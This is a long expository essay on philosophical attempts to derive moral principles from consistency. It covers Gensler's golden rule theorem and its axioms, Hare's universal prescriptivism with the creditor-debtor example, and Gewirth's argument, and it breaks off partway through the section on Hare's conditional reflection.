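# Deriving moral principles from consistency and the logic of agency

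## What a proof of ethics from consistency would have to do

Several philosophers have tried to derive moral principles from the requirement to be consistent, or from the bare fact that people act for purposes. Harry Gensler argues that a consistent person must follow a version of the golden rule. R. M. Hare argues that anyone who uses the word "ought" properly and knows the relevant facts will end up a preference utilitarian, who judges acts by how far they satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. Alan Gewirth argues that every agent must accept that all other agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

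A proof of ethics from consistency is appealing because many moral arguments stall when the two sides start from different values. A meat-eater and a vegetarian can agree on every fact about pigs and still disagree about whether to eat them. If wrongdoing were a kind of self-contradiction, one could argue any reasoner, even a machine, out of it using only what that reasoner already accepted, whatever its upbringing or tastes. Hume complained in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), that philosophers expected morality to reach "an equal certainty with geometry or algebra", although none of them had managed a single step of the demonstration. Gensler, Hare and Gewirth each later tried to provide such a demonstration.

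### Three things called consistency

A person is consistent, in the sense used here, if their beliefs could all be true together and their intentions, desires and prescriptions (instructions that something be done) could all be carried out together. For example, someone who believes that the library shuts at five every weekday and that it stays open until six on Tuesdays has at least one false belief, and can work that out without checking the library's opening hours.

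A person whose beliefs are all consistent can still be inconsistent about ends and means. For example, a woman wants to catch the seven o'clock train and believes she will miss it unless she sets an alarm, but goes to bed without setting one. Her beliefs may all be true, but her failure to act conflicts with the combination of that want and that belief.

Consistency can also mean judging one's own case as one judges similar cases. A man thinks his neighbour ought not to play the drums at midnight, but the next night he plays his own drums just as late, through the same wall, and sees nothing wrong with it. He has violated universalizability, the requirement that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case make the same judgement about every case with the same universal properties (roughly, features that one can describe without naming anybody).

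All three arguments get most of their moral content from universalizability, which is also the requirement that is hardest to justify calling "consistency." "He ought not to" and "I may" have different subjects, so as far as logic alone goes, both could be true, just as "he is bald" and "I am not" could. They conflict only if moral judgements depend on the features of a case and never on who is in it. Gensler (2017), in *Introduction to Logic*, describes this as one of the few principles that almost all moral philosophers accept. He openly uses "consistency" in a broad sense that includes impartiality and conscientiousness, which is keeping one's actions and desires in line with one's moral beliefs. This broad use is legitimate, but a reader who grants that contradictions are bad has not yet granted that partiality is a contradiction, so that claim needs a separate argument.

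### "Is" and "ought"

Hume had a more general worry about how statements about what ought to be could be deduced from statements about what is the case. Every system of morality he had read moved from one to the other without warning. Later writers shortened his complaint to the slogan "no ought from is", which they sometimes call Hume's Law.

How much the slogan rules out depends on what counts as a deduction. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), gives the example "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife". Logic alone does not make this inference valid, because an argument of the same form, "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers", has a true premise and a false conclusion. The inference about Fritz also depends on the meaning of "bachelor". Pigden reads Hume as denying only that logic alone can derive an "ought" from an "is", and as leaving open whether definitions of moral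 words could make such a derivation possible. Hume himself defined virtue in terms of what people approve of when they are unbiased.

Even the purely logical version is not strictly correct, as the logician Arthur Prior pointed out. From "it is raining" one may validly infer "it is raining or you ought to pay your debts", which contains an "ought" that the premise does not. But this "ought" is vacuous, because the inference remains valid if the clause about debts is replaced with "the moon is made of cheese". Pigden therefore adopts a slightly weaker rule, that nothing can appear non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it appears in the premises. So anyone who offers a proof of ethics has to explain where its "ought" comes from.

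Gensler starts by assuming that there is some strong reason to be consistent in his broad sense. He deliberately leaves open what that reason is, which might be God's command, self-interest, or the first duty of a rational being. Hare accepts Hume's Law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that anyone can escape the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements, so no one has to accept an "ought" because of any fact.

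Gewirth tries to avoid this obstacle by starting from the judgements that agents make about their own purposes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains. A burglar, for example, regards his burglary as worth doing, so the argument includes a value judgement from the start. But because it starts from agents' own judgements, the argument would, strictly speaking, prove only that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, not that they have them. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference, since an agent can have no better justification for thinking it ought to do something than that it logically must accept that it ought to.

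### Validity and true premises

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument can still have false premises. Gensler's *Formal Ethics* (1996) illustrates the difference with an old argument about God. If God does not want to prevent evil, he is not all good. If he is not able to prevent it, he is not all powerful. Either he does not want to or he is not able to. So either he is not all good or he is not all powerful. Philosophers have disputed those premises for centuries, but Gensler knows of nobody who disputes that the conclusion follows from them.

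He thinks this is typical. In *Formal Ethics* he reports that only five of the 178 philosophical arguments in an earlier logic textbook of his depended on a disputed principle of logic for their validity. If that is roughly representative, a long dispute over whether a published proof is valid usually means that its author has not stated all the premises.

Someone who finds the conclusion of a valid argument unbelievable can keep denying it without contradicting themselves, as long as they also reject a premise.

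### The "don't combine" form

Gensler builds this freedom into his requirements. He states each of them in a "don't combine" form, which forbids holding two things together without saying which to give up. (Other philosophers call such requirements wide scope.) For beliefs the requirement is:

□(A ⊃ B) ⊃ ∼(u:A • ∼u:B)

Here □ means "necessarily", ⊃ "if … then", ∼ "not" and • "and", while u:A stands for your believing A. Everything after the second ⊃ is an instruction. The whole formula means "If A logically entails B, don't combine believing A with not believing B."

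A consistency requirement should prohibit an inconsistent combination rather than take the form "if you believe A, then believe B", because the conditional form can require someone to act on a bad aim. Suppose a nephew wants his uncle dead and believes that only arsenic will kill him. Under the rule "if you want an end, take the means you think necessary", he must buy arsenic. Under the rule "don't combine wanting an end, believing a means necessary to it, and not taking that means", he can comply in other ways, most obviously by ceasing to want his uncle dead.

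"If p then q" and "not both p and not-q" are equivalent when both parts are statements. But in the if-then rule, the first part is a statement about the nephew and the second is an order. Once the statement is true, the order applies on its own. In the "don't combine" rule, the order covers the whole combination, so no separate order about arsenic follows even when the statement is true.

The form therefore keeps consistency from requiring horrible things, but it also makes consistency a weaker constraint. Gensler imagines having learned as a child to believe that people ought to beat up anyone short, just for being short. That belief entails that people ought to beat him up if he were short, and conscientiousness then requires him to want them to. Most people who imagine this vividly will find that they don't want it, and the easiest way for them to become consistent is to drop the belief.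 But a man who sincerely did want it would already be consistent. Gensler replies that such a desire probably rests on false stereotypes and would not survive better information. That may well be true, but it is a claim about psychology rather than logic.

To bind everyone, a proof of ethics from consistency must show that something an agent can give up conflicts with something the agent cannot, so that the only way to be consistent is to give up the first. Gewirth's candidate for what cannot be given up is being an agent, since nobody can give that up and still be doing anything. Hare's candidate is the use of moral language, which by his own account a person can do without.

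### Formal and substantive principles

A formal principle is stated with only logical words and variables, and names no particular kind of act as right or wrong. "Follow your conscience" is the standard example. *Formal Ethics* also allows a few very abstract terms, such as "believe", "desire", "act" and "ought", because there would be no ethics to formalise without them. "Don't steal" is a substantive principle (Gensler's word is "material") because "steal" names a concrete kind of act.

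Formal principles are comparatively easy to defend. Gensler tests them as logicians test patterns of inference, by looking for an absurd instance and rejecting or rewording the principle if he finds one. But a formal principle doesn't settle whether theft is wrong, or any other particular question, until somebody adds facts about what a given person believes and wants. Gensler accepts this limit, but Hare and Gewirth each start from something formal, the logic of a word or the structure of action, and try to derive a principle about what people should do. By Pigden's rule, they must have added the extra content at some point in the argument. Hare gets it largely from facts about what people prefer, and Gewirth from facts about what anybody needs in order to act successfully. Their critics dispute whether those facts are enough.

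### Kant's universal law test

The model for these arguments is a test that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1785: act only on a maxim (the principle behind an action, including one's reason for it) that one could at the same time will to be a universal law. Kant's example is a man short of money who considers borrowing some on a promise to repay that he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and nobody could borrow this way. Kant thought that some maxims, like this one, cannot even be conceived as universal laws without contradiction, while others are conceivable but impossible to will. Scholars still dispute what sort of contradiction he meant. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, sets out three readings: that universal practice would be logically impossible, that it would conflict with a natural purpose, or that it would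 defeat the agent's own purpose. She defends the third. The purely logical reading handles false promises well, because promising would die out under universal abuse, but it has trouble with violence. A world in which parents kill babies who cry at night, in order to get some sleep, is conceivable. John Stuart Mill objected that Kant never found a contradiction in immoral rules, only consequences that nobody would choose. Korsgaard also points out that Kant does not claim that immoral conduct is itself contradictory, which matters for every later version of the idea. The contradiction is in the universalized maxim, and a man who breaks his promises while everybody else keeps theirs need not be contradicting himself. Kant needs a separate argument for why the man must ask what would happen if everyone did the same, and he left that to a later part of his book.

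### Hare, Gewirth and Gensler

Hare (1919–2002) taught at Oxford for most of his career and set out his theory in *The Language of Morals* (1952), *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981). He stated the utilitarian conclusion in full only in the last of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his account of a dream, from his posthumous autobiography, in which he stands on a mountain top in the mist, delighted to have found a way of answering moral questions rationally. Then the mist clears, and he sees around him the graves of earlier philosophers who thought they had done the same.

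Gewirth (1912–2004) spent his career at the University of Chicago. *Reason and Morality* (1978) contains his main argument, and *Human Rights* (1982) followed. *The Community of Rights* (1996) draws political conclusions from his principle, including rights to economic democracy. *Self-Fulfillment* (1998) applies the principle to the good life.

Gensler is a logician and moral philosopher whose theory builds openly on Kant and Hare. He developed it in *Formal Ethics*. His *Introduction to Logic* (third edition, 2017) gives a symbolic proof of the golden rule. The table begins with him because he is the most recent of the three and claims the least.

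| | Assumption about the agent | What he sets out to derive | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensler | Ought to be consistent in a broad sense that includes being conscientious and impartial | The golden rule theorem: one must not treat another in a way one is unwilling to be treated in the same situation | Formal. Forbids a combination of act and attitude, and condemns no kind of act by itself |
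| Hare | Makes moral judgements, and fully understands how others are affected | A utilitarianism that gives equal weight to equally strong preferences | Substantive, and meant to settle moral questions generally. Does not bind someone who makes no moral judgements |
| Gewirth | Acts voluntarily for purposes of its own | The Principle of Generic Consistency: act in accord with the rights of others to freedom and well-being as well as your own | Substantive, and meant to bind every agent. Shows what agents must accept |

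We can assess each of these arguments by asking whether its conclusion follows once every premise is stated, and whether a consistent agent could reject one of the premises.

A proof of ethics from consistency needs both a valid derivation and a starting point that no agent can reject, and it can have one without the other. Gensler's derivation could be flawless and still not persuade a person who sees no reason to be impartial. Hare's could be flawless too, and the amoralist, who acts and reasons but makes no moral judgements, would still not be inconsistent. Hume added a further requirement. He wrote that anyone who thinks morality binds every rational mind must show that grasping it would move every well-disposed will, since "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Gewirth chose his starting point so that no agent could reject it, and most of the difficulty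 in his case is whether moral principles can follow from such a minimal premise.

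## Gensler's axioms and the golden rule theorem

In *Formal Ethics*, Gensler derives the golden rule theorem from four axioms. He words the theorem as "treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation". He chose axioms that philosophers of very different schools could accept. The most contentious is probably the axiom that people ought to be consistent, which is also the source of the "ought" in the theorem.

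### Commands, beliefs and desires

Logic usually deals with statements, which are true or false. "Don't brake" is neither, so Gensler needs a definition of validity that doesn't mention truth. He calls an argument valid if its premises are inconsistent with the contradictory of its conclusion. The argument "If you're accelerating, don't brake; you're accelerating; so don't brake" is valid because "brake" is inconsistent with its premises.

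Gensler marks a command by underlining a letter. Here an exclamation mark replaces the underline, so A means "You do A" and !A means "Do A". OA means "You ought to do A" and RA means "It is all right for you to do A". Since O and R apply only to commands, a letter directly after them needs no exclamation mark.

Because Gensler applies "ought" to commands, his system can distinguish "it ought to be that some who kill repent" from "it ought to be that some who repent kill." Both judgements involve somebody who kills and repents, so a system that simply put O in front of a description of that person could not tell them apart. Gensler marks as a command only the part that ought to happen, which is the repenting in the first judgement and the killing in the second.

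Gensler treats wanting as accepting a command, or saying it in one's heart. As before, u:A means that you believe A, and u:!A means that you will that A be done. Willing A means acting in order to do it if A is for you to do now, being resolved to do it if A is for you to do later, and wanting someone else to do it if A is for them to do. This is wanting in a strong, all-things-considered sense. Someone who lies in bed saying that she wants to get up this minute, but makes no effort to, does not want to in this sense. Accidents, such as tripping, are not willed, so they do not violate a requirement that people act as they believe they should.

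Rules of conscience need the "don't combine" form for the same reason that the rule about ends and means does in the example of the murderous nephew. The rule "if you believe you ought to do A, then do A" would require someone who believes he ought to commit mass murder to commit it.

People's actions are sometimes better than their beliefs. Gensler mentions a person who treats dark-skinned people fairly but believes that doing so is wrong. If this person followed the rule "If you believe an act is wrong, don't do it", they would start treating dark-skinned people unfairly. The reversed rule, "If you do an act, don't believe it is wrong", is good advice in this case, but a practising thief who followed it would approve of theft.

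### The four axioms

The table gives each axiom as a slogan and then in the symbols of Gensler's logic textbook.

| Axiom | Slogan | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptivity | Practise what you preach | □(OA ⊃ !A) |
| Universalizability | Make similar evaluations about similar cases | RA ⊃ (∃F)(FA • ■(X)(FX ⊃ RX)) |
| Rationality | Be consistent | Built into the rules of proof; one result is ∼(u:A • u:∼A) |
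| Ends-means | To achieve an end, take the necessary means | ∼((u:!E • u:N) • ∼u:!M) |

Prescriptivity is the principle that "you ought to do A" entails "do A", so it is inconsistent to say "all things considered you ought to do it, but don't". Gensler names this principle after Hare. It does not hold for every use of "ought", since "company policy says you ought to wear a tie, but don't" is consistent. The theorem also requires a weaker companion principle, □(RA ⊃ MA), in which MA means "A may be done". Accepting MA means consenting to the act, in the sense of not inwardly objecting to it. A chess player consents in this sense to losing a fair game, though she would rather win, but not to losing because her opponent cheated.

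Some philosophers deny that judgements about what one ought to do entail commands. Gensler points out that they can still accept the theorem if they think it objectionable, though not contradictory, to act against one's moral beliefs. They can drop the □ from both principles, and the proof still works.

The ends-means formula is the rule that the nephew could satisfy by ceasing to want his uncle dead. In the formula, E stands for attaining the end, M for taking the means, and N for the means being needed. Gensler derives the formula from the claim that "attain this end" entails "if this means is needed to attain it, take this means". He does not use it to prove the golden rule.

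Rationality is the hardest axiom to state. Gensler defines a completely consistent person as someone whose beliefs are logically consistent with one another and who believes everything that follows from them. Nobody is completely consistent, and Gensler doubts that anybody always ought to be. A man who has just seen his wife's car explode may believe that nobody could survive such an explosion and still be unable, for the moment, to believe that she is dead. If "ought" implies "can", he is doing nothing wrong. Nor would anyone have a duty to be consistent if a villain threatened to destroy the world unless they believed a contradiction. An unqualified axiom would also give rocks and trees a duty to be consistent. So Gensler restricts the duty to persons who are able to be consistent in the relevant way, who grasp or should grasp the logical connections, and whose consistency would not lead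 to disaster.

A lottery raises a more technical problem. Six people hold one ticket each, and exactly one of them will win. For each person, it seems reasonable to believe that they won't win. But if consistency requires people to believe the conjunction of everything they believe, they must also believe that nobody will win, which they know is false. Gensler is not sure that the six separate beliefs are reasonable. In case they are, he offers a narrower standard that requires only that every pair of accepted items be consistent and that a person accept whatever follows from any single item. The golden rule theorem still holds under this standard, because the required consent follows from one accepted item, the command to do the act.

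These repairs settle when the axiom applies, but not why anyone should obey it.

### Universal properties and tailored principles

Universalizability is the principle that if an act is all right, then it has some universal property F such that, in every actual or hypothetical case (■ in the formula), any act with F is all right. A universal property is a non-evaluative property that one can describe without proper names or pointer words such as "I" and "this".

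Gensler's example is a man tempted to steal his neighbour Pat's new computer. The act would be wrong, a theft of Pat's computer, and something "I" do, but none of these properties is universal, because "wrong" is evaluative, "Pat" is a name and "I" is a pointer word. The act's universal properties include being a theft of a new computer from a neighbour, greatly distressing the computer's owner, and having a blue-eyed agent.

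Universalizability covers hypothetical cases, which stops people from tailoring principles to favour only themselves. Perhaps only one person in the world is a blue-eyed, left-handed cellist with a scar on his chin and a cousin in the navy. If universalizability covered only actual cases, that man could adopt the principle that people of exactly this description may steal computers, and he would be the only person it favoured. Because hypothetical cases count too, he must also accept that Pat would be allowed to steal from him if Pat were the scarred cellist and he were the neighbour with the new computer.

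But universalizability does not determine which universal properties matter morally, so a principle can favour a race, a species or the clever without naming anyone. The agent's skin colour and the species of the creature affected are both universal properties of an act. "White people may enslave black people" therefore satisfies universalizability, as long as its holder accepts that others would be permitted to enslave him if he were black and they were white. "Humans may farm other animals" satisfies it in the same way. So does "the more intelligent may use the less intelligent as they please", provided its holder accepts that a much cleverer being would be permitted to do the same to him.

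Gensler asks people to imagine the roles reversed in every respect, so he doesn't need a list of morally relevant properties. Such a list would have made the system substantive and given anyone who disagreed with the list a reason to reject the theorem. In his notation, F*A means that F is the complete description of act A in universal terms, including every property, however trivial. In an exactly similar case with the roles reversed, the slaveholder has the slave's skin, family, history and fears, whether or not he thinks they matter, so he can't object that the comparison leaves out a relevant feature.

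So the test of a tailored principle is whether its holder is willing to be on the receiving end. Few people are sincerely willing to be enslaved in an imagined situation where they have a different skin colour. The result is much less certain for principles based on species. Someone who tries to imagine being a pig on a farm may have no firm reaction, or may sincerely say that people could eat her if she were a pig.

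Universalizability is also weaker than some kinds of impartiality. Gensler says it does not require anyone to promote everybody's good equally. Parents may care more for their own children than for strangers' children, as long as they accept that other parents may do the same. He also restricts his rules of proof so that one cannot use them to prove that violating universalizability is self-contradictory, a claim he calls controversial. His results about the golden rule therefore depend on accepting universalizability as a principle of ethics.

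### Proving the golden rule

Suppose a driver backs out of a parking space, dents a stranger's car and considers driving off without leaving a note. If she is conscientious, she won't drive off unless she believes that doing so is all right. If she is impartial, she won't believe that unless she also believes that it would be all right for the stranger to dent her car and drive off in exactly the same circumstances. If she is conscientious, she won't believe that unless she is willing for the stranger to do it. But she isn't willing, because the idea makes her furious. So if she drives off, she is either not conscientious or not impartial.

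In symbols the theorem is:

∼(u:!Aux • ∼u:(∃F)(F*Aux • ■(FAxu ⊃ MAxu)))

Aux means that you do A to X, and Axu means that X does A to you. The formula forbids combining acting to do A to X with failing to accept that X may do A to you in every case where X's doing so fits the complete description of what you are doing to X.

Gensler's own proof has 35 lines. It assumes that the agent could consistently do the act while withholding this consent, and derives a contradiction. On that assumption, line 1 below, which the agent accepts by acting, would be compatible with line 2. The steps are in the first person because they concern what the agent accepts.

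1. Do A to X.
2. It is false that X may do A to me in every exactly similar case.
3. It is all right for me to do A to X. (Otherwise I ought not to do it, and by prescriptivity "don't do A to X" would follow, which contradicts line 1.)
4. My doing A to X has some universal property G, and in every actual or hypothetical case any act with G is all right. (From line 3, by universalizability.)
5. My doing A to X has a complete universal description. Call it H. (Gensler assumes that every act has one, even if it is too long to write down.)
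6. Necessarily, any act that fits H also has G. (H includes every universal property of my act, and G is one of them.)
7. In some hypothetical case, X's doing A to me fits H, but X may not do it. (From lines 2 and 5.)
8. In that case, X's doing A to me has G. (From lines 6 and 7.)
9. In that case, it is all right for X to do A to me. (From lines 4 and 8.)
10. In that case, X may do A to me. (From line 9, because "all right" entails "may".)

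Line 10 contradicts line 7, so anyone who accepts line 1 is committed to consenting to the same treatment, and acting without that consent is inconsistent.

The derivation is valid, and the interesting objections are to lines 3 and 4. Line 4 needs universalizability, so someone who thinks he matters more than other people, but not because of any property he has, can reject it. Line 3 relies on the claim that if an act is not all right, then one ought not to do it. That is close to a definition for someone who makes moral judgements, but an amoralist who thinks that "all right" and "ought" apply to nothing would say that her act is neither all right nor something she ought not to do, just as a stone is neither polite nor rude. Gensler thinks that acting is enough to commit her to the belief that her act is all right. If he is right, the theorem covers people whom Hare's argument leaves out.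 But she can consistently deny that commitment by rejecting the link between "all right" and "ought".

The formula is also slightly stricter than the slogan. Gensler says "unwilling" can mean objecting, but the formula also rules out merely failing to consent. A thoughtless driver who never considers how she would feel if someone dented her car has not objected to anything. She is still inconsistent, because consistency in Gensler's sense includes accepting what follows from what one already accepts. This asks a lot of busy people, which is another reason for his qualifications about what people are able to do.

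Small changes to the argument produce related rules. In one version, a person imagines the action being done to their daughter instead of to themselves. In another, a smoker imagines suffering now the illness that his smoking will cause at seventy. Gensler's most general version, which resembles Kant's formula, requires people to act only as they are willing for anyone to act in the same situation, regardless of who is involved or when it occurs.

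### The masochist

Under the familiar golden rule, taken literally, if you want somebody to do something to you, you should do it to them. A patient who wants her doctor to remove her appendix should therefore remove the doctor's. The best-known counterexample is the masochist, who in Flores's *The Not So Golden Rule* (2018) reasons that because he wants Xavier to torture him, he should torture Xavier.

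Gensler's version does not support this reasoning, because it does not derive commands from desires. It forbids the masochist to combine torturing Xavier with being unwilling to be tortured himself in the same situation. He can comply by leaving Xavier alone, whatever he enjoys.

The theorem also has some force against the masochist if he tortures Xavier, because the phrase "in the same situation" covers Xavier's likes and dislikes. Gensler gives the example of a waiter who hates broccoli and has a customer who orders it. The waiter should imagine someone serving him broccoli in a situation where he likes it. Likewise, the masochist must imagine himself as a man who hates pain, has agreed to none of it and is begging for it to stop. Most masochists would object to anyone torturing them in that situation, since they enjoy pain only when they have chosen it. So it would be inconsistent for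 them to torture Xavier.

A few people might sincerely consent even to that. They would not violate the theorem, so Gensler would need something besides consistency to criticise what they do.

The rule concerns one's present attitude toward how one would be treated in the other person's place, but it is easy to misapply it by asking what one would want if one were in that place. Kant objected in 1785 that a criminal could use the golden rule to argue with the judge about to punish him, since the judge would not want to go to prison if she were in his place. Gensler answers that she can sentence him as long as she is willing now that a judge send her to prison if she were a dangerous criminal, regardless of what she would want once she was one.

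Simkulet (2014), in a review of Gensler's *Ethics and the Golden Rule*, complains that Gensler switches between wordings and that his preferred one makes this mistake easy. If an addict asks you to steal pills for her, the rule seems to support the theft, because you would presumably consent to somebody getting them for you if you were an addict. Simkulet proposes instead that we treat others as we currently want people to treat us if we were ever in their situation. The complaint about the English wording is fair, and Gensler has to keep reminding readers to say "willing that if". But his formula already contains Simkulet's correction, because it requires the agent's present consent to a conditional, not the consent the agent would give as an addict. Simkulet's wording also brings back a problem that Gensler had removed. Because it requires us to treat others as we want to be treated, a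 person with terrible desires would again have to act on them.

### Ways of becoming consistent

Once the driver sees that she is inconsistent, she can go back and leave a note, or she can become willing that other people dent her car and drive off. If she is sincerely willing, her position is consistent with the theorem. Merely giving up her belief that driving off is all right won't help, because she would then be acting without thinking her act permissible, which violates conscientiousness.

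Someone who makes a judgement without acting on it can become consistent just by changing the belief. Gensler (1986), in *A Kantian Argument Against Abortion*, uses a golden rule of this kind. If you are consistent and think that stealing is normally permissible, you will consent to people stealing from you in normal circumstances. You don't consent to this. So, if you are consistent, you won't think that stealing is normally permissible. Gensler notes that this conclusion is about whether someone can consistently hold a view, not whether the view is true. The argument doesn't apply to readers who consent to being stolen from, since the second premise is then false. For the rest of the article, Gensler assumes that his readers would object to being robbed, blinded or killed.

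The paper also extends the rule to abortion. Gensler imagines a pregnant woman who injects a drug that has no effect on her but causes her child to be born blind. Almost everyone objects to their own mother having done this, although as a foetus they could not have objected to anything. So they cannot consistently think it permissible to blind a foetus. He thinks similar reasoning more or less forces people to accept that abortion is wrong. Wilson replied in *On a Kantian Argument Against Abortion* that neither the general principle nor its application to abortion rests on a sound argument.

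The application is the easier of the two to resist. If somebody blinds a foetus, it grows into a person who has to live without sight, and readers who imagine the case object to that person's suffering. After an abortion, there is no later person to imagine. A reader who considers whether she consents to the idea of her mother having had an abortion may sincerely have no objection, and then the argument gives her no reason to change her mind. Another reader may object strongly, and for her the argument works, so the same theorem and the same facts about pregnancy lead the two readers to different conclusions.

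### Knowledge and imagination

Gensler accepts that consistency alone does not rule out terrible conduct, and he treats the formal principles as necessary but not sufficient for good moral thinking. In his fuller account of moral rationality, people should also know the facts, including how their actions will affect others, and imagine vividly and accurately what it would be like to be in those people's place. They should also find out where their own attitudes came from. He sums up the procedure as know, imagine, test for consistency, then act.

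Gensler gives the example of Electra, a woman who believes that electric shocks are pleasant. She shocks other people and is willing for them to shock her, so she satisfies the theorem while doing harm. One small shock corrects her factual mistake. She no longer wants people to shock her, so it would now be inconsistent for her to shock anyone else.

Other cases are less straightforward. Mona hates herself and wants everyone else to hate her. Gensler would help her understand why she feels this way and take a more balanced view of her good and bad points, so that she regains what he calls "a healthy self-love". In another example, a Nazi hates Jews so much that he wants people to kill him if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare called such a person a fanatic. Gensler would attack the false racial theories and the upbringing that produced the hatred.

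Electra has a false belief about electricity, and anyone can see that it is false without making a value judgement. Mona may have no false beliefs, and calling her attitude unhealthy is a value judgement that does not come from the four axioms. The Nazi's case is somewhere in between, because many of his beliefs about Jews are false, but his hatred might remain even if they were corrected. So when Gensler says that reason can correct flawed desires, he sometimes means that facts can correct them and sometimes relies on a view about which desires are good to have.

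A more recent article, *The golden rule of ethics*, contrasts two readings of the rule. It attributes the consistency reading to Gensler and Thomas Carson, and an older reading based on rational desire to A. T. Cadoux and Paul Weiss. It argues that the two are compatible and may complement each other. Gensler's treatment of Mona and the Nazi suggests that his rule needs both consistency and rational desire to guide people reliably.

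Flores objects to the demand for imagination, arguing that nobody can accurately imagine being someone else, so no one can follow a golden rule that requires it. In the film *Being John Malkovich*, Craig crawls through a small door and experiences whatever the actor John Malkovich is experiencing. Flores argues that this is incoherent. If Craig really had all of Malkovich's experiences, including his reactions to them, nothing would distinguish the two, and only one person would be having the experiences. If Craig is still aware of being Craig, his experience differs from Malkovich's, and he cannot know that he has Malkovich's experience right.

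This argument does not affect the theorem, because the proof does not mention imagination. The driver can find out, without reproducing anyone else's state of mind, that she is unwilling to have strangers dent her car and drive off. Gensler's wider account asks for vivid awareness only as far as is practically possible, and awareness of another person's state of mind can be accurate without reproducing it. A nurse who has never had a kidney stone can know that it hurts terribly and that the patient wants the pain to stop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* goes further and doubts that following the rule requires empathy or role-taking, since people can often follow it by keeping to accepted norms of reciprocity.

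Flores has a better point about Gensler's practical alternative to exact similarity, which lets people imagine themselves with only those properties of the other person that they think are or might be relevant. Flores objects that this is no longer accurate imagination. It also lets bias back in. A factory owner who considers how he would feel about working in his own factory may picture the hours and the wages but forget that the workers cannot afford to leave. The exact version of the test would include that fact, but nobody can fully describe another person's situation, so in practice people have to choose what to include.

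Flores's last objection is that the golden rule adds nothing to ordinary moral principles. When somebody follows it and does something bad, its defenders say that the person had defective desires or overlooked something. Flores takes this to show that the verdict really comes from ordinary moral principles. He is right that the theorem cannot replace those principles, and Gensler says the same, but it can still change what people do. Gensler retells a story that the Brothers Grimm published in 1812, about a family who make the grandfather eat alone from a cheap wooden bowl because he spills his food and has broken a good one. The parents find their small son carving a bowl for them to eat from when they are old, and they bring the grandfather back to the table. They have noticed that they object to their son doing to them what they are doing to the old man, and of the ways to become consistent,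 they choose to change how they treat him. They do this without being taught a new moral principle or a new fact about old age.

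## Hare on moral words and putting oneself in another's place

Gensler treats prescriptivity and universalizability as axioms. R. M. Hare thought everyone who makes moral judgements has already accepted both, because they are part of what "ought" means. Hare argued in *Abortion and the Golden Rule* (1975) that a philosopher contributes to a practical issue mainly by showing which arguments about it are good, and that moral philosophy therefore needs a logic of the moral concepts.

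### What "ought" means

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare distinguished descriptive from prescriptive meaning. A statement is descriptive to the extent that facts determine when people can correctly use it. It is prescriptive if it entails a command, either alone or together with factual premises. For example, "you ought to visit your sick mother" entails "visit your sick mother".

Someone who sincerely accepts a statement, such as "Lund is a university town in Sweden", believes it. Hare called it a tautology that someone who sincerely accepts a command addressed to himself obeys it, provided that the time has come and he is able to. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, a study of Hare's moral philosophy, describes the difference in terms of states of mind, with statements of fact expressing the speaker's beliefs and prescriptions expressing the speaker's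 desires.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson had already analysed "this is good" as "I approve of this; do so as well". Hare thought Stevenson had confused telling people to do something with getting them to do it. A sergeant who shouts "halt" has told his men to halt even if they march on. Hare could therefore hold, as Gensler later did, that commands can contradict each other regardless of how people respond.

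Hare also held that "ought" is universalizable, in the sense already explained, and overriding, which means that a person's moral principles prevail over their other principles when the two conflict. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, notes that the overriding character of "ought" plays no significant role in Hare's argument. Hare called his view universal prescriptivism because he took moral judgements to be universalizable prescriptions.

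### The creditor and the debtor

Hare's best-known example comes from *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors who don't pay into prison. B wants to have A locked up, and wonders whether he can say that he ought to. He reasons as follows:

1. I ought to put A into prison because he will not pay me.
2. Anyone in my position ought to put his debtor into prison if he does not pay. (From line 1, by universalizability.)
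3. C ought to put me into prison. (From line 2, since C is in the same position towards me as I am towards A.)
4. Let C put me into prison. (From line 3, by prescriptivity.)

B is not prepared to accept line 4, so he has to give up line 1.

B reaches line 4 from line 1 by logic, but logic doesn't require him to reject it. A remorseful debtor could accept line 4 without contradicting himself. B rejects line 4 because he doesn't want to go to prison. Hare compared this to Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers test a hypothesis by trying to falsify its consequences. In Hare's version, a person's own inclinations take the place of observations.

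B also needs facts, such as who owes what to whom and what prison is like. Hare thought it irrational to prescribe something without knowing what it would involve. In one of his examples, a visitor to Egypt says "yes, please" to a cup of coffee without realising it will be Turkish coffee, which he will dislike. On Rønnow-Rasmussen's reading, a fact is relevant if knowing it would change what the person is prepared to prescribe. Hare has no separate list of morally relevant facts.

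Imagination matters most when C does not exist. The creditor then owes nobody anything, so he could accept line 2 without worrying about himself if universalizability covered only actual cases. Because it also covers hypothetical ones, he has to ask whether he can prescribe that his creditor jail him if he were in A's position, with A's fears and family.

Even if all of this works, B has learned only that he cannot say he ought to jail A, not that he ought not to jail him. Hare allowed that B could decline to make any moral judgement, or could judge that he neither ought to jail A nor ought not to, and then jail him only because he wants his money. Hare also admitted in 1963 that he had no argument against a creditor who hated bad debtors so much that he sincerely wanted to go to prison if he became one.

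### Conditional reflection

The 1963 argument therefore depends on what the creditor happens to want for himself in the imagined case. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to show that anyone who fully understands the debtor's position must share the debtor's aversion to prison, at least as regards that case. He compared two sentences, which Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes in full and which amount to these:

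1. I now prefer, with a certain strength, that x happen if I am ever in that situation.
2. If I were in that situation, I would prefer, with the same strength, that x happen.

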